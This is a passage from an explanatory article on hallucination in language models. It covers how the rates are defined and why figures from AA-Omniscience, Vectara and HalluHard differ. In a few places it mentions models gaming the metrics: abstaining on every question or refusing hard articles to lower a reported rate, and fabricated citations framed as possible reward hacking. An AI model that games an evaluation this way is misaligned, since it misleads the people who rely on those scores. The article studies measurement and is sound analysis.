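# Hallucination rates in language models on constrained and open-ended tasks, and what they mean for deployment

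## What a hallucination rate is, and what makes a task constrained or open-ended

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Models sometimes present as fact a statement that is false or unsupported by the document they were given to work from. Researchers call this hallucination, and it reads just as fluently as the rest of the text. A hallucination rate counts hallucinations as a share of questions, individual claims, whole answers, or only the responses that were not correct, and the number means little unless the reader knows which of these was used. One long answer can contain fifty claims, so a model that gets 2% of its claims wrong may still have an error in most answers of that length.

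Published hallucination rates run from below 1% to above 90%. People usually explain this spread by dividing tasks into constrained and open-ended ones. In a constrained task, the answer is a fixed option, a short checkable fact or a restatement of a supplied text. In an open-ended task, the answer is free text, with no outside limit on what or how much it claims. This distinction helps a little, but it groups together tasks on which models fail in quite different ways.

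### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) estimates that a thousand English words come to roughly 1,300 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, they steer it towards following instructions and giving helpful answers. No step in the generation cycle checks whether a statement is true, so the same process produces real and invented references, and they look alike.

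In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Giving answers that change arbitrarily between attempts is called confabulation, a subtype of hallucination that *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* attributes to answering without enough knowledge.

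The better output would have been an abstention, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the Kalai paper, shows how much this matters with results from SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions. The company's o4-mini model was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but its hallucination rate per question asked was almost three times as high. Counting only the questions each model answered, the rates were about 76% and 54%, so the newer model abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, but it was still wrong on more than half of those it answered.

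A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before its final answer. Developers often let users set the reasoning effort, meaning how much of this working the model may produce. The working helps on some problems. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials, partly because the model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) and not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out first and reliably reached the correct answer, one. Intermediate working does not help with a birthday that was never in the training data, so the model has to be given that fact.

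Grounding means supplying the model with facts. In a grounded task, the model must rely on a text that is included in the request or retrieved by a search tool. In a closed-book task, it has only what it learned in training. Most assistants now come with search. Grounding prevents some errors but introduces others, since a model can misread a source it retrieves, as Sharpton and colleagues point out.

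### Errors, contradictions and falsehoods

Mistakes such as misspelled words and poor plans are not hallucinations, because they assert nothing false about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) describes an agent (a model that takes actions, here in a web browser) instructed to click "Submit" on a payment form that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. If the agent says it will now click "Submit", it has hallucinated a button. Describing the page correctly but pressing "Cancel" would be a planning error, which needs a different fix.

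The line between an error and a fabrication is finer for citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the same work, and as a fabrication if the same mistake makes it point to a different real one. Naboulsi concedes that this is the part of the scheme most open to being called arbitrary. Researchers have to draw the line somewhere, but two careful teams could draw it differently and report different rates for the same answers.

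The oldest distinction among hallucinations is between intrinsic ones, which contradict the supplied text, and extrinsic ones, which go beyond it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. If an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says the agency rejected it, the hallucination is intrinsic. A sentence about the "Parisian Tiger", hunted to extinction in 1885, is extrinsic, because no such animal existed and nothing in the input supports or refutes the claim. Early research on summarisation counted an extrinsic addition as a hallucination even if it happened to be true, because the task was to report what the document contained. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, applies the same rule to training data, counting a correct statement as a hallucination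 when no training example supports it. This is why the definition includes unsupported statements as well as false ones.

An answer can contradict a supplied text and still be true of the world. Liu and colleagues imagine telling a model in a prompt that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asking where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while a researcher working on general question answering would mark it correct.

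### Should the word cover every factual error?

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard test set with a scoring method) presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, defines hallucination narrowly. A model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its input (intrinsic hallucination) or its training data (extrinsic hallucination). Whether the output is true of the world is a separate matter, which the paper calls factuality. For example, a model whose training data stops in 2023 might say that the latest Summer Olympics was in Tokyo. That answer is out of date, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data. The same is true of a popular myth that the model learned from its training text.

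They mainly argue that the two problems need different solutions. Teaching a model to abstain when uncertain reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, while supplying documents improves factuality. They also argue that confusing the two problems has distorted measurement. TruthfulQA, a widely used test of common misconceptions, is often presented as a hallucination benchmark, although the errors it catches are mostly human falsehoods that models reproduce faithfully. Its answer key has also aged. It listed recreational cannabis as illegal everywhere in Asia, which stopped being true for a time when Thailand decriminalised it.

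Defining hallucination by a model's training data is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what that data contains. Bang and colleagues work around this by writing their questions from Wikipedia, which they assume every major model has trained on, and counting wrong or unverifiable answers as hallucinations. This closely resembles a test of factual accuracy on Wikipedia topics. They report that it ranks models much as SimpleQA does, which they class as a factuality test. The dispute over definitions therefore probably affects how a score is interpreted more than the score itself.

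Kalai and colleagues note that the two definitions would catch the same falsehoods if the training data contained no errors, because a false statement could not then have come from it. Real training data is full of errors. One line of theory defines hallucination without reference to truth. In the framework that *Innovation* (2026) builds on, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia.

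Many researchers still use "hallucination" in the broad sense. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with world knowledge, and faithfulness errors, which depart from the prompt. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that this division confuses the source of an error with the test that detects it. Differing definitions of hallucination are part of the reason that *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, gives no pooled figures.

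The broad sense of "hallucination" is safer for deployment decisions. A doctor who acts on a wrong dose is no better off if that dose appeared in the training data. The narrow sense is useful afterwards, when working out what to repair.

Liu and colleagues propose to leave the word alone and make each evaluation declare its assumptions. An evaluator names a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the state of a web page), says which part of it the model can see, and fixes a policy $P$ for which source wins when two conflict. Each claim $c$ in an answer $y$ to an input $x$ then comes out true, false or unknown, and the answer hallucinates if at least one claim comes out false:

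$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

Here $C(y)$ is the set of claims in the answer and $T$ is the rule that assigns the verdicts. In the Holmes case, we only have to decide whether the passage or the real world takes precedence. The rule also varies between papers. Liu and colleagues do not count an "unknown" claim as a hallucination, but Bang and colleagues count unverifiable answers to their short questions as hallucinations, because each question has an answer in Wikipedia.

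Liu and colleagues' proposal is less convincing where it tries to exclude confident answers that arise because training rewarded confidence. Their formula depends only on the claim, not its cause, so Kalai's invented birthdays still count. That seems the right result for anyone who can observe only a model's outputs.

### Four questions to ask of a task

A task can be described by how many answers are possible, whether the request includes a source, how many claims the answer makes, and how many turns the exchange takes, rather than as constrained or open-ended. Five ordinary tasks differ considerably on these four points.

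| Task | Possible answers | Source supplied | Claims made | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a code from a list | As many as the list holds | Usually the record and the list | One | One |
| Recalling a date | Hundreds or more, one of them right | None | One | One |
| Summarising a report | Countless acceptable wordings | The whole report | Many | One |
| Drafting a legal memo | Countless, with different arguments | Sometimes a case file or a search tool | Dozens, including citations | One or a few |
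| Multi-turn medical consultation | Countless | Only what the patient has reported so far | Several per reply, adding up | Many |

Recalling a date and summarising a report are both usually classed as constrained tasks, though they have little in common. When a model recalls a date, it has no source to consult and only one answer is right. A report can be summarised well in more than one way, but it contains all the information the summary needs, and a reader can check the summary against it line by line.

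The number of possible answers affects how easy grading is and how often a blind guess succeeds. A guess at a birthday can be wrong in 364 ways, while a guess at a true-or-false question can be wrong in only one. A short list of answers does not prevent hallucination. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to assign invented species names to a category but could answer "NA". About a third of the 11,399 responses assigned a category anyway, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%. Forcing output into a fixed template does not prevent hallucination either. Sharpton and colleagues warn that a template controls the form of an entry but not whether it is true, so an invented value can still fit the field.

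A source can be complete, partial or absent. Partial sources are awkward, as the legal memo shows, because a search tool may return the wrong precedents, or the model may misdescribe the right ones. Naboulsi quotes fabrication rates of 17 to 33%, from earlier work by Magesh and colleagues, for commercial legal research tools, even though these tools query a case-law database before answering.

The more claims an answer makes, the more chances it has to be wrong, and counting claims takes judgement. Bang and colleagues split a sentence about the flag of Japan's empress into two claims, that the flag features a chrysanthemum and that its background is white, because either could be false alone. Kalai and colleagues observe that an all-or-nothing rule treats a biography with one false date and a biography with ten alike as "errors", and that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. A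 citation adds the claim that the cited work exists. In Naboulsi's experiments, asking post-trained models for citations sharply increased fabrication, and by more than asking for an equally long answer did.

The number of turns in a conversation matters because earlier messages become part of the source. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy in the second message and the twelfth reply states that the patient has reported no allergies, the reply contradicts the source, but a grader who sees only that reply cannot catch the error. A model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and cannot use text outside it. Even within the window, models are weaker at recall. On *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that applies Liu and colleagues' definition in simulated environments, the leading models made few errors about what was directly in view and noticeably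 more about what they had seen earlier.

### The other meaning of "constrained"

Some researchers use "constrained" for a prompt that sets many requirements, such as exactly eight references, all of them journal articles from the last five years. Constraints of this kind can raise the hallucination rate, whereas limiting the model to a short list of options tends to lower it. The short list restricts what the model can output, but extra requirements reduce the number of true answers while leaving false ones as easy to produce as before. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026), the share of Claude Sonnet's references that could be confirmed as real fell from 38% to 12% when a publication-date window was added to a closed-book request, though nearly all the references carried dates inside the window. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi,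 2026) reports that real conference papers were relabelled as journal articles when the prompt allowed only journal articles.

Not every requirement has this effect. Claude Sonnet's share of confirmed references rose to 48% when Zhao and colleagues asked for a broad survey of a topic, presumably because the model could again cite well-known papers. A legal memo can be open-ended on all four scales and still be heavily constrained in this other sense if the request fixes the jurisdiction, the years and the conclusion the precedents must support.

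## Measuring hallucination when the answer or the source is fixed

A hallucination rate is easiest to measure when the grader has something to check the answer against, such as an answer key for a short factual question or the original text for a summary. The two kinds of test can give very different rates for the same model. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on a leading test of factual questions and 13.6% on a leading summary test. The gap arises partly because the tasks differ and partly because the tests use different denominators.

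### Asking and grading short questions

AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, shows the procedure for short questions. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics across law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025).

An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the weak ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page and not of Python. The team also tried the questions on models from many labs and used the results to keep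 the set difficult. The rates therefore measure errors on questions that only an expert would be expected to answer, and are weak evidence of how often a model errs on everyday ones.

The models answer without search or documents. They are told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. Without the statement about admitting ignorance, the test would partly measure whether a model had guessed that it could abstain.

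A judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) then compares each reply with the key and assigns one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, the key is 24.8. A reply of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. Some of the grading rules are debatable. A reply that admits ignorance and then offers two possible names counts as an abstention, even if one of the names is right. A reply of "1.5" is incorrect if the key gives the software version as "1.5.0", so an incomplete answer can be counted as a hallucination.

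With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, Jackson and colleagues compute three figures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Both figures depend on the open answer format, because with four options to choose from, a quarter of blind guesses would be correct. Neither uses the confidence a model might state alongside its answer.

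### One set of answers, three rates

Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions and give no partly correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 450 |
| Wrong | 100 | 23 |
| Abstained | 100 | 527 |
| Wrong, as a share of responses that were not correct | 50% | 4.2% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 2.3% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 11.1% | 4.9% |
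| Net score | 70 | 42.7 |

Model B has the lower rate in every row, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the denominator. Model A's rate is about twelve times Model B's under the AA-Omniscience definition, but only a little over twice as high when measured as a share of answers given. Someone who saw only the 50% and 4.2% figures would probably reject Model A, even though it gave 350 more right answers.

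The share of all questions answered wrongly is the most useful rate for planning, because it predicts how many errors a given workload will produce. The share of given answers that are wrong is more useful to someone reading an answer, because it estimates the chance that the answer is wrong. The AA-Omniscience rate is mostly useful for judging whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly.

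Model A suits work in which a person checks each answer before relying on it and a missing answer is costly, such as a researcher looking for leads. Model B suits work in which wrong answers would slip through, such as filling in a drug database overnight, provided that someone or something else can deal with the blanks. We can put a number on the choice by counting a right answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as $-k$. Model A then scores $800 - 100k$ and Model B scores $450 - 23k$, and the two are equal at

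$$k = \frac{800 - 450}{100 - 23} \approx 4.5$$

Model B is the better choice if one wrong answer does more harm than about four and a half right answers do good. The net score sets this ratio, $k$, at 1, which favours Model A and is far too lenient for a drug database. The break-even point rises if abstentions also count against a model, since Model B leaves 527 questions for someone else to answer.

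The AA-Omniscience rate can also go up when a model improves. If Model A learned the answers to 50 of the questions on which it had abstained, it would still give 100 wrong answers, but its rate would rise from 50% to 67% because the denominator would shrink. Something similar happened in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It had higher accuracy than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). The newer model attempted more questions and got more wrong, but wrong answers rose only from about 22% to 24% of all questions, and the net score did not change.

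### How the lowest rates moved in a year

The lowest published rate fell from 26% to about 4% between November 2025 and November 2026, though not in a straight line.

| Period | Version | Lowest rate | Accuracy of that model | Highest accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | v1 | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 16% | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) |
| Spring 2026 | v1 | 17% (Grok 4.20) | Not shown | 57% (GPT-5.5) |
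| Autumn 2026, before the revision | v1 | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) | Not shown | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| November 2026 | v1.1 | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon) | At least 45% for Carbon | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The first row comes from Jackson and colleagues. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. The spring figures come from a board Artificial Analysis published when GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, and the autumn figures come from one it published after Claude Fable 5.1 came out. The last row comes from the current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, except for Carbon's accuracy, which is a lower bound from press coverage.

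Claude 4.5 Haiku's low hallucination rate in 2025 came mainly from abstaining. It answered only 16% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest, or about 22% of all questions, so more than half of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered at least 45% of questions correctly and, with a hallucination rate of 4.2%, at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly. This is a large improvement both in answering correctly and in abstaining instead of answering wrongly.

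Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it must be wrong on about 12% of all questions. That puts its hallucination rate at about 57%, more than ten times Carbon's, even though it has the highest net score on the leaderboard. Anyone choosing between the leading models of late 2026 therefore faces the trade-off between Model A and Model B.

The change of version limits comparison between the last row and the others. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced v1.1 on 27 October and reported that models' net scores were 2 points lower on average, with a median drop of 0.6. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's methodology page, the new set has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous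 or wrong. It warns against comparing scores directly across versions.

Removing an easy question that every model answers correctly lowers accuracy and the net score but does not change the hallucination rate, because correct answers are not in that rate's denominator. The new and corrected questions could raise or lower the rate. Since the revision made the test slightly harder overall, it is unlikely to explain a fall from 26% to 4%.

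### How the denominator goes missing

The news article *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) states in its page description that Gemini 4 Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". It also reports that Grok 4.2, the best performer in an earlier comparison, hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex open-domain questions. But both percentages are shares of the responses that were not correct, not of all questions. Carbon hallucinated on at most 2.3% of all questions, as calculated above. Grok's overall rate depends on its accuracy. If it had answered half the questions correctly, it would have hallucinated on about 11% of the total.

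The newsletter item *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* also makes this mistake. It defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. These cannot both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, and 88% of that is about 40% of all questions, which fits the net score of 13 that the item also quotes. An earlier item from the same newsletter, *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, defined the rate correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* comes closer than the first item but calls the rate the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts", which would be 100% for every model if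 taken literally.

Voss took the 22% from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The report's main text states, "Across 26 models, hallucination rates range from 22% to 94%". It explains how the net score works but does not give the denominator of the rate. It also says that a lower rate implies a model is more knowledgeable or better at knowing when it is unsure. Only the second can be safely inferred, because Claude 4.5 Haiku appears near the top of the report's chart with 16% accuracy.

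The report's list of highlights is more misleading. It puts the same range under a heading about models struggling to tell knowledge from belief, directly before results from KaBLE, a separate test of that ability. United Nations University repeated the highlight and presented 22% to 94% as the results of the knowledge-and-belief test, without stating what the percentages were out of.

The AA-Omniscience rate always overstates the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, because that share has a larger denominator. It can also badly understate the chance that a given answer is wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that MiniCPM5-2B, a small model, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the total right, with a hallucination rate of 22%. The best model in Stanford's chart has the same rate, yet about 70% of the answers MiniCPM5-2B gave were wrong.

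### What distorts a question test

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1% in the autumn of 2026. It has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), far fewer than leading models. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in May that the model declined most questions, which earned it a net score of −1, the best in its size class. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, is third on the current board with 8%, very likely for the same reason.

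The net score only partly corrects for this. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model abstaining on every question would have scored zero, which would have ranked it fourth of 36 at launch. They suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers in a future version. A model that answered every question and got half right would then score 25, beating the model that abstained. The leading models now score far enough above zero that abstaining on everything would no longer earn a high rank, but it would still produce a hallucination rate of zero. A published rate should always come with the accuracy or the share of questions attempted.

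Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys cause some correct answers to be counted as hallucinations, and the lower the true hallucination rate, the larger the share of the measured rate these errors can make up. If 10 of the 1,000 questions in the worked example had wrong keys and Model B answered five of them correctly, five of its 23 measured hallucinations would be errors in the test. The same five errors would make little difference for a model with 400 wrong answers. Artificial Analysis corrected some faulty questions from the first version in v1.1, even though its agent had already filtered for ambiguity.

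Leaked questions are harder to detect. A model that has trained on the questions and answers can repeat the answers without knowing much about the subject. This raises accuracy and the net score, but it can raise or lower the hallucination rate, because the memorised questions drop out of the denominator. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. It published 600 of the original 6,000 so that developers could test their own models, then removed those from v1.1 and released a new public sample. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This gives only limited reassurance, because the company chose the public sample to match the private set. If a later model does much better on the public questions, that would suggest it had trained on them.

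The leaderboard can also contain errors. An earlier version from Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.1 Opus at 0%, although the launch announcement had given it 48%. A score of 0% would mean the model gave no wrong answers on thousands of expert questions. It had previously been wrong on about 30% of them, so missing data is the more likely explanation.

Overall scores also hide differences between subjects. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health. A hospital and a law firm using the same test could reasonably have picked different models. Jackson and colleagues caution that the public sample of 600 is too small to support results for individual subjects.

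### Checking a summary against its source

A grader can check a summary against its source text without an answer key. The most thorough way is to split the summary into separate claims and look for each one in the text. Suppose a company report states that revenue rose 4% to £12 million, and the summary reads "Revenue rose 4% to £12 million on strong exports". The percentage and the amount are in the report. If the report never mentions exports, the third claim is unsupported and counts as a hallucination. The grader can then report the share of claims that are unsupported, which is one in three here, or the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim.

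Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs the best-known leaderboard of this kind. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles that it keeps private and asks for a concise summary of each that uses only the passage, draws no inferences and is no longer than a fifth of the original. Vectara's own classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), scores each summary as a whole from 0 to 1 rather than checking each claim, and a score below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The published rate is the share of summaries that fail, however many errors each contains. A rate of 10% could therefore mean that only about 1% of claims are hallucinated, if each summary makes ten claims and each failed summary contains one error.

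The prompt tells the model to reply with a fixed sentence if it cannot summarise a text, and Vectara excludes these refusals from the hallucination rate. A model could therefore lower its rate by refusing difficult articles. To expose this, Vectara also publishes an answer rate, and its chart of the top 25 included only models that had summarised at least 95% of the articles. The average summary length, which Vectara publishes too, is also worth checking because shorter summaries make fewer claims that could be hallucinated.

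Vectara introduced this version in November 2025, after the leading models had scored close together on the original set of 1,000 articles. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and include technical manuals, legal texts and medical material. Hallucination rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Models did worse on complex articles and generally did worse on longer ones. The models also rank differently on AA-Omniscience, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the lowest rates at launch. Knowing when to abstain and keeping to a source appear to be separate skills, so a good result on one test is weak evidence about the other.

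In later figures, Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for 15 models, with a model from Ant Group the lowest, and Voss quotes 7% for GPT-5.4 from a July 2026 update. Stanford HAI's range a year earlier was 1.3% to 2.9%. It attributes the difference to a different set of models, but the change of articles probably explains much of it. Stanford HAI describes the source texts as CNN and Daily Mail news stories, but its 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite matches the model's rate on Vectara's newer, harder set of articles.

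Gemini 3 Pro's two hallucination rates from November 2025 have different denominators. Its 88% on AA-Omniscience was a share of the expert questions it had failed to answer correctly from memory, equivalent to about 40% of all questions. Its 13.6% on Vectara's leaderboard was a share of whole summaries, written with the source in view. Even when both rates cover all responses, one counts answers and the other counts summaries, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much a source helps.

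Vectara's figures also depend on the classifier. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) examines the limits of HHEM and of judge models that work without examples. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, grounds a model's output in retrieved documents.) The paper proposes FaithJudge, which gives a judge model examples of hallucinations that people marked in other models' summaries of the same article. Its verdicts agreed with human judgements notably more often than those of existing automated methods. But people must first label summaries of every article in the test, which is feasible for a fixed set and much less so for new texts.

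## Measuring hallucination in free-form answers and conversations

A free-form answer has no answer key and often no source text to check it against. To measure hallucination, a grader has to identify the answer's claims and then find evidence to check them. This takes more judgement than marking short answers, and most of those judgements affect the measured hallucination rate.

### From an answer to a rate

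The grader, usually a judge model, first splits the answer into separate claims, as it would with a summary. The sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1867 and is still widely admired, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes, plus a remark about admiration. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the grader would rewrite "She won the second in 1911" as "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911".

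Next, the grader sets aside whatever it can't check, such as opinions, advice and hedges. It would probably drop the remark about admiration. Both steps already affect the result. If the sentence had given the wrong birth year, one claim in three would be false, but a grader that treated "born in Warsaw in 1867" as a single claim would report one in two.

The grader then looks for evidence on each remaining claim and decides whether the evidence supports it. If the grader finds no evidence either way, whether the claim counts as a hallucination depends on the evaluator's definition. The evaluator can report the share of checked claims that are hallucinated (the claim-level rate) or the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim (the response-level rate).

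FActScore (2023) established this method by checking model-written biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) extended it to other subjects by using Google. According to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), SAFE has a model write a search query for each claim, read the results, and repeat this five times before giving a verdict. The model sees only the short snippets on the results page, so it can reject a true claim because the support is in a table or footnote further down the source page, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

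Many researchers still use SAFE, but newer judges open and read the sources. Fan and colleagues built one that fetches web pages and PDFs, picks out the most relevant passages, and stops searching when it has enough evidence. To test it, two postgraduates labelled about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took around ten hours. The new judge agreed with them on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

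The new judge leads SAFE by about seven claims out of 120, so it is probably better, but by an uncertain margin. A judge that disagrees with people on one claim in eight can distinguish a 30% hallucination rate from a 60% rate, but not 2% from 5% unless someone corrects for its mistakes.

### Why the claim-level and response-level rates differ

Suppose a model writes ten answers of 40 claims each, and eight of the 400 claims are false. If the false claims fall in five of the answers, the claim-level rate is 8 out of 400, or 2%, and the response-level rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%. The response-level rate depends on how the errors are spread across answers as well as how many there are.

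| Where the eight false claims fall | Claim-level rate | Response-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| All in one answer | 2% | 10% |
| In five answers | 2% | 50% |
| One each in eight answers | 2% | 80% |

The claim-level rate is the relevant one for someone who uses individual facts from an answer separately. A lawyer who files a whole memo needs the response-level rate, because one invented precedent can make the whole memo unusable. Neither rate measures how serious the errors are.

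A response-level rate also takes more work to measure, because the grader has to check every claim. If an answer has 40 claims and one is false, a grader who checks five at random will find the error only one time in eight. A random sample of claims is enough to estimate a claim-level rate, but the result depends on how the claims are averaged. If one answer has 10 false claims out of 100 and another has none out of 10, pooling the claims gives 9%, while averaging the two answers' rates gives 5%.

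### HalluHard

HalluHard is a benchmark of multi-turn conversations on subjects where errors matter. It has 950 starting questions: 250 on law, 250 on research, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' study of commercial legal research tools. One is whether a witness can testify that the accused told them, the night before the crime, that he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30.

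A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns. Outside coding, every question ends with an instruction to cite sources for factual statements. The judge checks whether each cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues give the example of an answer claiming that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and citing the SimpleQA paper. The paper is real and the reference is correct, but SimpleQA required answers that do not change over time.

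Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks whether they use software that does not exist. An answer might install an invented package, or call a function named "read_jsonl" that the pandas library does not have. The judge marks the whole response as hallucinated if it contains even one such error, so the coding rate is measured per response, while the other three are measured per claim.

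To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 questions in each of the three citation subjects and graded five claims per response, for at most 1,500 claims per subject and model. In coding, they used all 200 questions, which gave 600 responses. The table shows the two models they tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Law (claims) | Research (claims) | Medicine (claims) | Coding (responses) | Published average |
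|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Without search, the averages ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, a small model. Larger and newer models generally did better. All of these models came out in 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

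The published average combines rates measured in two different units. Across the three subjects scored by claim, Opus 4.5 averages 71% without search and 31% with it, while GPT-5.2 averages 61% and 46%. Search therefore helped Opus more than the published averages suggest. The project's website, HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives both models' rates with search as about 30%, which is right for Opus but too low for GPT-5.2.

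These rates are high partly because the scoring is strict. Under the instructions for legal claims, the judge must fail a citation if any detail is wrong, including the year or page number, and must fail a description that the source supports only in part. A true statement with a wrong page number therefore counts as a hallucination. Opus 4.5's 84% on research questions is the share of claims that failed these checks, and the share that was false could be much lower. The strict standard is reasonable for a lawyer who has to cite the right page, but it overstates the problem for a student who wants the general idea.

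### What search fixed and what it left

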